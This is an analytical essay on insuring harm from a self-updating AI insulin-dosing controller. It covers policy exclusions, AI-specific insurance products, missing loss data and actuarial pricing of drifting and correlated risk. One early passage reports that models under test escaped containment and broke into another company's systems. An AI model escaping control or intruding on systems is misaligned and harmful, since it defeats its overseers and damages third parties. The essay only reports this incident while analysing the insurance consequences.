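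The patient's lawyer must therefore decide whether to use the most damaging evidence of breach, a message in which a manager admits knowing about the overdoses, because the insurer would use the same message to deny cover. If the company has little money of its own, using the message could leave the patient with a judgment that nobody pays. A test of actual knowledge also gives the company a reason not to read its logs, which an insurer can counter by requiring the company to read them.

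A learning system might itself aim at the harm. The exclusion is judged from the standpoint of the insured, which is the company, so a model's learned goal should not trigger it. Other policy terms may still limit coverage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped containment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, a post-mortem with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, a policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

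### How strict liability widens the window

Strict liability makes companies liable for less foreseeable harms than negligence law does, but it doesn't change which harms are too expected to insure. The exclusion for expected harm depends on what the company expected, whichever branch of law makes it liable.

| What the company did or knew | Negligence | EU product liability | Ordinary liability cover |
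|---|---|---|---|
| No test could have found the fault | Not liable | Liable, unless the development-risk defence applies | Pays if the company is liable |
| Only a $2 million trial would have found it | Not liable | Liable | Pays |
| Skipped a $10,000 replay | Liable | Liable | Pays |
| Knew that exercisers were having dangerous lows, and carried on | Liable | Liable | Courts may differ |
| Knew that the update was bound to injure them | Liable | Liable | Does not pay |

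The losses in the upper rows are expensive for insurers. Suppose the company runs its weekly replay, and one update in 200 still injures someone at a cost of $5 million. Under negligence law, the insurer pays little beyond legal fees. Under strict liability, it also pays damages averaging $25,000 per update, or $1.3 million a year. These losses satisfy fortuity better than any others because nobody was even careless, but they are also the hardest to assess because nobody foresaw them.

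Where the law has no development-risk defence, the insurer also covers faults that nobody could have discovered. If update 36 injured 30 patients who had a condition no doctor had described, their claims would total $150 million. Strict liability does spare the patient's lawyer the awkward choice, because the patient can win without proving what any manager knew.

Public policy makes some losses uninsurable. Several American states, including Florida, bar companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct. Such damages made up most of the Autopilot verdict against Tesla.

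### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers wrote most of the liability policies that cover AI today without AI in mind, so the wording neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. The insurance industry calls this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" 20 years ago, when insurers discovered they were covering computer break-ins that their premiums didn't account for.

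The dosing controller's maker benefits if its product liability policy doesn't mention AI, because an overdose is a bodily injury from a product, and these policies cover such injuries whatever the product contains. CSIS reports that this cover remains available for now. Its account includes a grid, which the Geneva Association adapted from Aon's work, of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight lines of corporate insurance. The grid lists cover as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90.

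Insurers dislike policies that are silent on AI, because they carry a risk for which they charged nothing. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover and so has an interest in the claim, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent policies. Silent wording could also leave buyers' claims in dispute, according to a think-tank report described in September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

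### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers rely on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or policy amendments, that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists them. CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to product liability, so it is the most relevant to device makers.

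Whether CG 35 08 would apply to the controller depends on how the form defines generative AI. The form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition covers any system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", with text, images, audio, video and code as examples. The insurer would argue that a dose is a response to a glucose reading. The company would reply that nobody calls an insulin pump generative AI, and that every example is something a person reads, watches, hears or runs. American courts usually read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, so the company has the better argument, but it could still lose.

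Other insurers' definitions leave no such room. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes one that covers any machine-based system that generates predictions, content or decisions from input data. The controller fits that definition, as does much software that companies have used for years. W. R. Berkley's endorsement goes further and bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough to remove cover. Berkley has one version for policies that protect directors and professionals and another for general liability.

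It is harder to establish how widely insurers use these exclusions than how many have asked to. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41%, with under 1% refused. Both approval rates could be right if most of the remaining requests were still undecided, since regulators approved nearly all the requests they decided.

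Approval allows insurers to use exclusions but doesn't require them to. AIG obtained approval and said it had no current plans to use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed in July, expected the filings to lead to exclusions soon but thought their real extent would become clear only as customers renewed their policies. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on policies. Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

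### Brokers' objections and the first disputes

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of companies, dislike broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported in October that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, expected such exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle also pointed out that there had been very few claims. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is becoming impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

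Update 36 illustrates Studer's point. The patient's seizure arose out of a late run, a meal, a sensor reading, a missing cap and a learned dose. A policy that covers injuries from a medical device, but not injuries arising out of AI, would leave the insurer and the company arguing about which of these mattered. Even a mechanical fault, such as a motor that pumps too much insulin, might fall under a broad exclusion if the AI had ordered the dose.

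Insurers also have a reasonable case for exclusions. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole faulty batch, so that one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. An insurer with no loss history has little basis for pricing that risk. Excluding it is at least honest if the customer notices, but a company that renews its policy every year without reading the amendments may learn of the exclusion only when it claims.

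Lyons, writing in December 2026, treats the main lawsuits over the new wording as still to come. Until courts decide some of them, lawyers can only draw on older cases about the phrase "arising out of", which American courts have often read as requiring only a loose causal link.

### Who sells explicit cover

A small group of insurers instead sells policies that name AI. Several of the sellers are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies backed by other insurers' money. Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re back one of these agents, Armilla, according to Araullo (2026), *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe the main products, which pay for quite different things. "Hallucination" in the table means false output that a model presents as true.

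| Product | What it pays for | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure (since 2018) | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | A limit for each guarantee; premium rises with use; regular reporting |
| Armilla (since 2025) | Underperformance, hallucination, inaccuracy, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC (since 2025) | Agents' hallucinations, infringement of intellectual property, data leaks | Up to $50 million; tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
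| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies that use it; claims-made |
| AXA XL endorsement (since 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative AI |

A claims-made policy, such as Testudo's, covers claims that people bring while it is in force, regardless of when the harm began. If an update raised patients' average glucose and damaged their eyes over ten years, the company would be covered only if it had kept renewing the policy until they sued.

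These policies would do little for the patient with brain damage. They do not name bodily injury as a covered peril, though a policy triggered by lawsuits might in principle cover hers. They mostly insure companies that sell or use software against the costs of wrong answers, and the amounts of cover are small. OpenAI, which has far larger exposures, reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million through Aon, and CSIS considers even that well short of the claims against the company.

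### Does anyone insure drift?

Munich Re advertises aiSure as protection against drift, and Leung and colleagues found Armilla positioned the same way. Leung and colleagues define model drift as a quiet decline in performance when real-world data move away from the training data, which can happen even if the model's weights are frozen. For example, a frozen dosing controller would drift if a new, faster insulin came onto the market. Update 36 is the opposite case, because the patients stayed the same and the weights changed.

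Under aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on a performance measure for a defined use of AI, and the policy pays if actual performance falls below the agreed level. Leung and colleagues describe it as a performance guarantee that the maker gives its own customers and Munich Re backs. This could suit the hospital, because its claim rests on the company's promises and ordinary liability insurance would probably not help it.

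A performance guarantee can miss harm to a subgroup if it uses the wrong measure. Suppose the company had guaranteed the hospital that dangerous lows would occur on no more than 1% of nights. The rate after update 36 was 0.59%, so the guarantee would not have paid. If the guarantee had instead measured how far average glucose was from the target, the update would have counted as an improvement. Only a separate measure for evening exercisers, whose rate had reached 5% on nights with high bedtime glucose, would have triggered a payment. Even then, the money would have gone to the hospital, which held the guarantee, and the patient's own claim would have remained.

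It is unclear whether any of these insurers requires the model to stay fixed. Leung and colleagues worked from public materials and did not examine signed contracts, and the public descriptions of aiSure leave it unclear what happens if the customer's system changes its own weights. A guarantee based on measured results could allow any number of updates, because the insurer would see a decline in performance whatever caused it, and regular reporting would let it act early. But Munich Re also evaluates the systems it insures, as it did with an AI mortgage-screening tool, and an evaluation applies only to the version tested. AIUC's audit has the same limitation unless the auditors repeat it. A buyer whose system updates every week should get the insurer's answer in writing before making a claim, because the policy might cover only an earlier version.

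### What the loss data leave out

Insurers price most risks from records of past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses invented loss scenarios for AI agents because no systematic claims history exists for them yet. Leung and colleagues found that no seller of explicit AI cover had published the year-by-year claims record that actuaries normally use. Armilla and AIUC had been selling such cover for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish its figures.

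In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals reported that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those losses were fully insured. Because such surveys count professionals who remember a loss, they don't measure how many losses occurred. The insurer Coalition (2026) has claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders, but the data concern AI in cyberattacks and related fraud, so they provide little information about injuries from medical devices.

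Because they lack claims data, researchers count incidents and lawsuits. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) cites figures from Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% in four years and passed 700 by the end of 2025. A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits appeared in the autumn. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deepfake cases and copyright suits dominate the early record, and that companies that merely use AI barely appear in it.

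None of these collections is a fair sample. MIT, which runs an incident tracker, warns that voluntary reporting biases the data to some degree. Court cases are a different selection again. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared about 988 recorded incidents with the opinions of US federal courts. More than a quarter of the incidents concerned AI safety, failures and limitations, a category that would include a dosing error. That category had no clear counterpart in the opinions, so an insurer relying on them alone would learn a lot about copyright but almost nothing about malfunctions.

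Incident counts also lack a denominator. Ten overdoses among 10,000 patients is a thousand times the rate of ten among ten million, but a database of newspaper stories cannot supply the number of patients or nights.

The gap is widest for systems that learn in use. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper matched 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026 against their list of AI threats and found none caused by model drift, although seven insurance products publicly cover it. Drift may have caused no harm so far, since high-stakes systems rarely change their weights, but the records probably wouldn't show it if it had. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classified 1,901 incidents by type of risk, subject, the level at which the harm fell and the organisations responsible, with no label for whether the system had changed since release. Armilla sorts its database of lawsuits by attributes such as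 system type, industry and legal theory, but not by whether the system had changed.

Such a database would probably never record Update 36 as drift. In January the fleet had about 350 dangerous blood sugar lows a week, and after the update it would have about 413. People who take insulin expect lows, so the 63 extra patients each week and their doctors would see nothing unusual. If a newspaper reported the woman's seizure, a researcher would classify it as a malfunction. Only someone who compared the doses from two versions of the weights could tell that learning had caused the harm.

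*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an incident database that would record the product version and any available logs, and CSIS wants the US standards agency NIST to build one modeled on aviation's confidential reporting system. Recording the version would make it possible to link an injury to an update, and it would be easy to add the date of the last change and whether a person approved it. The best data on the controller already exist, since the company has every dose and reading and can calculate rates over 70,000 patient-nights a week. An insurer could ask for all of these data before signing and for new figures each week afterwards.

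## Pricing a risk whose probabilities keep changing

Even an insurer that received every dose and reading from the controller would have to turn them into a price. Actuaries usually do this by assuming that next year will resemble past ones. When a device changes every week, they also have to decide how much they can infer from a January with few incidents about the version released in September.

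Suppose an insurer covers every lasting injury that the 10,000 controllers cause in a year, and each injury costs $1 million.

### What goes into a premium

To calculate the expected loss in a premium, an insurer multiplies the probability of each possible loss by its size and adds the results. Suppose it covers 10,000 patients with one device each, and a lasting injury leads to a $1 million claim. If 0.1% of patients suffer such an injury each year, the insurer expects 10 injuries and $10 million in claims, or $1,000 per device. Expenses, such as lawyers and claims staff, might add $2.5 million.

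The premium also includes a charge for uncertainty, because some years will have more injuries than average. If injuries are independent of one another, the standard deviation (the typical distance between a year's total and the average) is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2 injuries. An insurer with $20 million available for claims would then run short in about one year in 600. Premiums supply half of that money and investors the rest. If the investors want 8% a year more than a safe investment pays, their $10 million costs the insurer $0.8 million. The total premium is then $13.3 million, or $1,330 per device.

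The insurer can charge so little for uncertainty because it covers many patients whose losses are independent. Expected losses grow in proportion to the number of devices, but their standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The standard deviation is more than three times the expected loss for 100 devices, and about 3% of the expected loss for a million.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes pricing AI cover by multiplying severity, probability and usage by factors for the system's design, its sector and the risk that one cause hits many customers at once, then dividing by one minus the profit margin. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms adopting AI, with an insurer that also charges for a much worse "stress" loss and raises its prices after a run of claims or when its capital is low. The modellers chose the size of those charges, so the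 simulation cannot show what a real insurer would need to charge. All such formulas need a probability of loss, which is hard to estimate for a system that keeps changing.

### Too few injuries to count

Lasting injuries are rare enough that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. Suppose the insurer has watched the fleet for *n* device-years and seen no injury. If the true yearly rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The insurer can therefore take 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one injury more than 95% of the time.

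One year without incidents with a frozen controller gives 10,000 device-years and an upper bound of 0.03%. At that rate the insurer would expect to pay at most $3 million a year. If the weights change every week and the insurer treats each version as a new system, each version has only about 192 device-years of data. The upper bound is then about 1.6%, and the expected loss could be as high as $156 million a year.

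The insurer needs a way to give old evidence partial weight. Consecutive versions share most of what they have learned, so evidence from earlier versions is still useful. But treating a year of updates as one system assumes that no update mattered, and update 36 did.

### How much weight old evidence deserves

Actuaries have long had a method for this, called credibility theory. It combines a customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

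estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × group average, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

In the version that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, *k* is the random variation in one unit's results divided by the variation in true rates between customers. If the true rates of similar customers differ little, *k* is large and the group average gets most of the weight.

Suppose devices like the controller injure 0.1% of patients a year on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The random variance of one device-year is about 0.001 and the variance between devices is 0.001², so *k* is 1,000 device-years. If the whole injury-free year counts, *Z* is 0.91, the estimated rate is 0.009%, and the insurer expects to pay $0.9 million in the next year. If only the latest week counts, *Z* is 0.16, the estimated rate is 0.084%, and the expected loss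 is $8.4 million. The group average is also uncertain, because almost no medical devices change their own weights every week.

Credibility theory in this form assumes that a customer's true rate stays constant. When the probabilities that generate losses change over time, a condition called non-stationarity, past losses are a misleading guide to future ones. A Society of Actuaries essay on climate risk describes credibility theory and similar tools as fundamentally backward-looking, because they assume the future will look like a weighted average of the past.

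A weighted average can still work if the weights allow for change. In the simplest model of a moving rate, the true rate takes a random step each year, up or down, and the insurer sees it only through a noisy count of injuries. Let *q* be the variance of the yearly step divided by the variance of the noise. Once the insurer has many years of records, the best weight for the latest year is

*K* = (√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*)/2,

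and each earlier year gets (1 − *K*) times the weight of the year after it.

| Share of the weight | Drift variance equals sampling variance (*q* = 1) | Drift variance is one hundredth of it (*q* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 62% | 10% |
| One year earlier | 24% | 9% |
| Two years earlier | 9% | 8% |
| Everything older | 6% | 74% |

Drift does not have to be dramatic to make old records nearly useless. If a fleet is expected to cause 10 injuries a year, the actual count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The first column describes a fleet whose expected injuries typically shift by about that much each year, say from 10 to 13. Even with fifty years of records, an insurer could estimate that fleet's current rate no more precisely than with 1.6 years of records on an unchanging system. With the slower drift, the limit is equivalent to about 10.5 years of such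 records.

Pricing is also easier under the random-walk model than it would be with the controller, because the model's steps are as likely to go down as up, while the controller's reward pushed bedtime doses in one direction for months. If the expected number of injuries rises by *d* every year, these weighted averages eventually lag *d*/*K* behind, where *K* is the weight on the latest year. If injuries rose by two a year, an insurer that put 10% of the weight on the latest year would eventually undercharge by about $21 million a year. With 62% on the latest year, it would undercharge by about $3.2 million, but its price would vary more in calm periods.

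For AI in general, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that harmful incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst incidents became more costly, going from a chatbot's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The paper acknowledges that its incident figures are noisy and cover only a few years. If both trends are real, an insurer that relied on old claims would overestimate how often it will have to pay and underestimate how much.

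### One update, ten thousand patients

Correlated losses are losses that tend to happen together, as they would if a bad update raised the risk for all 10,000 patients on the same day.

Suppose the injury rate still averages 0.1% a year but now varies from year to year. In 99 years out of 100 the rate is about 0.05%, and the insurer pays for about five injuries. In the other year a bad update raises everyone's rate to 5%, and the insurer pays for about 500. The expected loss is still $10 million (0.99 × 5.05 + 0.01 × 500 ≈ 10 injuries), but the standard deviation rises from about $3 million to about $49 million.

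Insuring more devices does not help, because every extra device receives the same bad update.

| Devices insured | Standard deviation as a share of expected loss, independent injuries | The same, with a 1% yearly chance of a bad update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 316% | 583% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 493% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 492% |

To pay for the bad year, the insurer would need about $490 million in capital beyond the $10 million it expects to pay. At the same 8%, that capital costs $39 million a year. The premium rises from $13.3 million to about $52 million, even though the average patient is no more likely to be hurt. No company would pay that much extra for weekly learning that earns it $1 million a year.

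Covering more manufacturers spreads the risk better than covering more devices. If an insurer covered 100 companies like this one, each with its own model and its own updates, the standard deviation would fall to about half the expected loss. If all 100 built their products on the same outside model, the standard deviation would be as large relative to the expected loss as it is for one company.

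Correlation also makes the price hard to defend. There is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without a bad update, and in that case the insurer would pay about $5 million a year in claims. The company would complain, citing its claims records, that the insurer's expected losses are twice the actual ones. A rival that priced from past claims alone would offer cover at half the expected cost, and its price would probably seem right for a decade.

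### What insurers charge for not knowing

In these examples the insurer knew the odds. In the 1990s Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues studied how insurers set prices without knowing them. They asked underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, to price hypothetical policies. In some versions experts agreed on the probability and size of a loss, and in others both were unclear. For earthquake cover, the underwriters wanted roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much when both were unclear. For the controller, a surcharge of that size would add $4 million to $8 million to a $10 million expected loss.

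Insurers' prices also depend on why a probability is uncertain. In 2011 Laure Cabantous, Kunreuther and colleagues compared the prices insurers set when experts agreed on a vague range and when experts gave conflicting exact figures. Insurers charged more for floods and hurricanes when the experts conflicted, but less for fires. All these studies used hypothetical policies, so underwriters did not risk losing customers by quoting too high a price.

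An insurer that doesn't know the injury rate has reason to add some ambiguity surcharge, even if it isn't averse to ambiguity itself. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%, the expected loss is the same as if the insurer knew the rate was 0.1%. But any error in the estimate applies to all 10,000 patients, so their losses are correlated. This raises the standard deviation of total losses from about $3.2 million to $5.9 million.

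The economist Martin Weitzman took this much further in a 2009 paper on climate change. With limited data, nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary, and averaging over the possibilities produces a "fat tail", in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss above $1 million, and that the chance halves whenever the loss doubles. Losses between $1 million and $2 million then have a 5% chance and add at least $50,000 to the expected loss. Losses between $2 million and $4 million have a 2.5% chance and also add at least $50,000, as does every doubling after that. If losses have no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman's version concerned human welfare instead of money, and relied on the assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer.

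William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of catastrophe. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on asteroids and many other remote dangers. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the answer is no longer infinite if there is a limit on how much a catastrophe can matter, and that thin tails can justify just as much precaution. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where economists set the limit.

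Weitzman's critics are right that the controller's losses are bounded, because injuries to 10,000 patients at $1 million each cannot cost more than $10 billion. But his practical worry remains. An update that injured every patient would add $1 million a year to the expected loss if its yearly chance were one in 10,000, and $10 million if it were one in 1,000. The larger amount would double the expected loss, and three years on the market is too short a record to show which probability is right.

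### Pricing from tests instead of claims

Lukasz Szpruch and colleagues proposed in *Insuring AI* (2025) that insurers use tests to price AI risk before there are any claims. Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, argue that historical data do not suit systems that learn and change behaviour as they run. They want continuous monitoring, a review after every modification, and lower premiums for companies that can show their systems are safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls test results "quasi-actuarial data". Repeated tests estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks on it show how badly it can fail.

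When a system's weights change weekly, insurers can learn about the current version from tests but not from its claims record. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, early nuclear insurers had very little data but estimated the rate of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000, which was about 50 times too optimistic. So experts can price a danger before claims arrive, but other experts with much the same evidence can be badly wrong. The nuclear example is also an imperfect guide to these AI systems because reactors don't change how they work every week.

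To show that a version's injury rate is below 0.1% a year, the insurer would need 3,000 simulated device-years, or about 1.1 million nights, without an injury. The 20,000 nights in the change plan described earlier, if all were injury-free, would show only that the rate is below about 5.5% a year. Running 1.1 million simulated nights a week is possible, but the simulator would have to correctly predict which nights end in brain damage.

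Near misses can reveal a change in risk sooner than injuries do. In January the fleet had about 350 dangerous lows a week, or 18,200 a year. If 10 of those led to lasting injury, there was about one injury per 1,820 lows. After update 36 there were about 413 lows a week. Weekly counts around 350 vary by about 19 through chance alone, so the extra 63 would stand out within a week. At the same injury rate, injuries would have risen from 10 to about 12 a year, and an insurer counting only injuries would need about 35 years to become equally sure of the change. An insurer that tracks the weekly lows can therefore raise its price, or ask questions, long before anyone sues.

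The shortcut works only if each low is as dangerous as before. The additional lows from update 36 occurred mostly in sleeping patients, who are less likely to notice and eat something. An insurer that kept using one injury per 1,820 lows would see the increase in lows but underestimate its cost.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tested a similar approach for AI agents on invented data, where the researchers knew the true risk of each task. Prices that used records of each agent's actions missed the correct figure by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price for each product. The records were better for ranking agents by risk than for estimating exact probabilities, but a ranking would still help an insurer decide whom to charge more.

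An insurer can also restrict how the system operates. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proposes that the policy set the algorithm's decision threshold, such as the score above which a medical program flags a scan. Software can enforce such a rule more reliably than an insurer can police a doctor. But a threshold of 0.3 keeps its meaning only if the model continues to give similar scans similar scores. For a system that changes its own weights, a limit on the output, like the 15% limit on the controller's dose, is a safer basis for setting the premium.

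### Modelling catastrophes

Property insurers have long faced correlated losses, since one hurricane can damage houses all along a coast. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry came to rely on catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms, give each a yearly probability, estimate the damage each would do to the houses an insurer covers, and add up the results. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* reports that these models have greatly improved loss projections, but that doubts remain about whether they capture all the relevant uncertainty.

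A catastrophe model of the controller would simulate bad updates instead of storms. These might come from a flawed reward, a faulty batch of sensors or an attack on the training data. Estimating the damage is much easier than estimating the probabilities, because the insurer knows how many devices run the shared weights and can simulate what each fault would do to them. Meteorologists have more than a century of hurricane records, but the 1% yearly chance of a bad update in the example above is only an assumption. If the chance were 2%, the expected yearly cost of bad updates would double from $5 million to $10 million.

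Even a model with rough probabilities can show an insurer that it might face 500 claims from one customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that the industry build such scenarios for AI, and argues that traditional methods help least with this part of pricing.

### Shorter policies, later claims and lower limits

If probabilities change too fast for a yearly price, the insurer could sell cover for a shorter period, such as a week, and reprice the controller at every update. A week's share of the $10 million expected annual loss is about $192,000. If tests showed that a new version would injure 5% of patients a year, that week's price would be about $9.6 million, and the company would keep the old version. Weekly pricing would therefore discourage dangerous releases as well as cover the harm they cause.

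The gain depends on how quickly someone notices a fault that the tests missed. If the company restores the previous weights within a week, a bad update injures about 10 patients instead of 500. The yearly expected loss then falls from $10 million to about $5.1 million, and the standard deviation from $49 million to about $2.5 million. Fast detection would help this insurer more than any improvement in its statistics. Ten injuries in one week would be obvious in a fleet that usually has about five a year, if doctors report them promptly. Slow harm such as eye damage would not appear as a sudden cluster of injuries, so the weekly price would stay wrong without anyone knowing.

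Short policies also leave the customer with some of the risk. A company buys insurance partly so that bad news does not ruin it, but if the insurer reprices the policy every week, bad news about the current version of the AI system raises the price immediately. The company can avoid the increase only if it can return to an older, safe version.

Claims-made cover helps an insurer with injuries that take years to reach court. The insurer does not have to guess in 2026 what juries will award in 2034, because it can change its price eight times by then. Again, the company takes on the risk the insurer gives up. Suppose update 36 injured ten patients, four of whom sued before the policy expired in December. If the insurer then refused to renew, or renewed without covering update 36, the company would have to pay the other six claims itself.

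Caps keep the insurer's loss finite, however likely extreme losses are. *Algorithmic Insurance* borrows the caps used in medical malpractice policies, which limit both the payment for each claim and the total for the policy period. It prices the remaining risk from the average loss in the worst outcomes instead of the average across all outcomes. In the worst 1% of years, the controller's average loss is about $19 million if injuries are independent and about $500 million with the bad update.

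A total cap of $50 million lowers the insurer's expected loss to about $5.5 million and the standard deviation to about $5 million. The insurer could sell that policy at a sensible price, but in the bad year it would pay for only 50 of the 500 injured patients.

### How insurers priced cyberattacks

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the best available evidence of how insurers handle a risk that keeps changing. It also has scarce data and correlated losses. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for international financial supervisors, lists limited history, evolving threats and interconnected systems as the reasons pricing is hard, according to Insurance Portal's *Non-affirmative coverage a growing regulatory concern*. Even after 15 to 20 years of data, past incidents have limited value for predicting new ones (techUK,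 2026), and leading insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses.

Insurers were slow to price the wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The loss ratio for U.S. cyber insurance, meaning the share of premiums that goes on claims and usually the cost of defending them, reached 66.9% in 2020 and fell to 41.6% by 2023, according to Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. Customers had improved their security, but they were also paying far more. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that total premiums rose by 61% in 2021 and 48% in 2022, while the number of policies fell by 6.8% in 2021. Among American insurers, the average premium per policy rose from about $690 in 2020 to about $1,860 in 2022, though part of that increase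 may reflect a change in who was buying.

Cyber insurance prices have since fallen while losses have risen. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports that the American loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, while claims rose by 20%. Rates nevertheless fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. Christopher Graham of the rating agency AM Best told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, whereas this time they are falling faster as losses grow. According to Insurance Times, the broker Lockton also found that premiums fell by 11% in 2025 while incidents rose by 20%. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* considers two outcomes, a gradual rebalancing or a long period of underpricing followed by a sharp correction like the one in 2021.

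The surveys of the 1990s predict large surcharges for uncertainty, but cyber insurers have been cutting their prices in spite of it. Competition seems the most likely explanation. An insurer that charges for a danger nobody has seen lately loses customers to one that doesn't, and the same would happen to a cautious insurer of the controller during years without accidents.

The market has nonetheless been profitable. Loss ratios on standalone cyber policies averaged 48% over nine years, despite two poor years, according to a 2024 Fitch analysis in Insurance Journal. Insurers can therefore live with a changing risk if they can reprice every year and limit what they pay, but the loss ratios don't show whether they have priced a catastrophe correctly. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 91% chance of nine years without one. Three companies now provide more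 than 60% of the world's cloud computing, Hinton notes, and one failure could hit much of an insurer's business at once.

Better inspection probably helps, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% over the period it studied. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020, which it attributes largely to careful selection and help with security. But ranking insurers by results would produce a gap even if all were equally skilled, and large random claims widen it. The insurance group Starr had a loss ratio of 96% in the NAIC's figures for 2024 and under 4% in Hinton's for 2025. Beazley's ratio was low in both years, at 9% and 16%, which looks more like skill.

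The controller would be harder to insure than a typical company's computers. American cyber insurers had about 4.4 million policies and nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, so they could see a change in the odds of a claim within months. The controller's insurer would have one customer and about ten injuries a year. Cyber claims have also tended to settle quickly, although Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update* reported signs that this was changing, as more claims came from third parties such as people whose data had leaked. Injury claims usually take longer, so the insurer would learn of its mistakes later.

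Attackers are also exploiting software flaws faster, taking 2.3 years on average in 2018 and about 10 hours now, according to CrowdStrike figures that Hinton cites. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that insurability depends on time as well as probability, because companies and insurers use the time between a danger appearing and a loss occurring to respond. The controller's company has at most a week between updates, and a bad dose can injure someone on the first night.

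Cyber insurers have also kept their own exposure small. According to the NAIC, they passed on roughly 50% to 65% of their 2022 premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to Hinton, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the share at 28% even for the average breach at an insured company. A business can often absorb the rest of the loss from a data breach. If insurance covered the same 28% of a $1 million brain injury, the patient would receive $280,000 from the insurer and would have to get the other $720,000 from the company.

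## Compulsory insurance and shared pools

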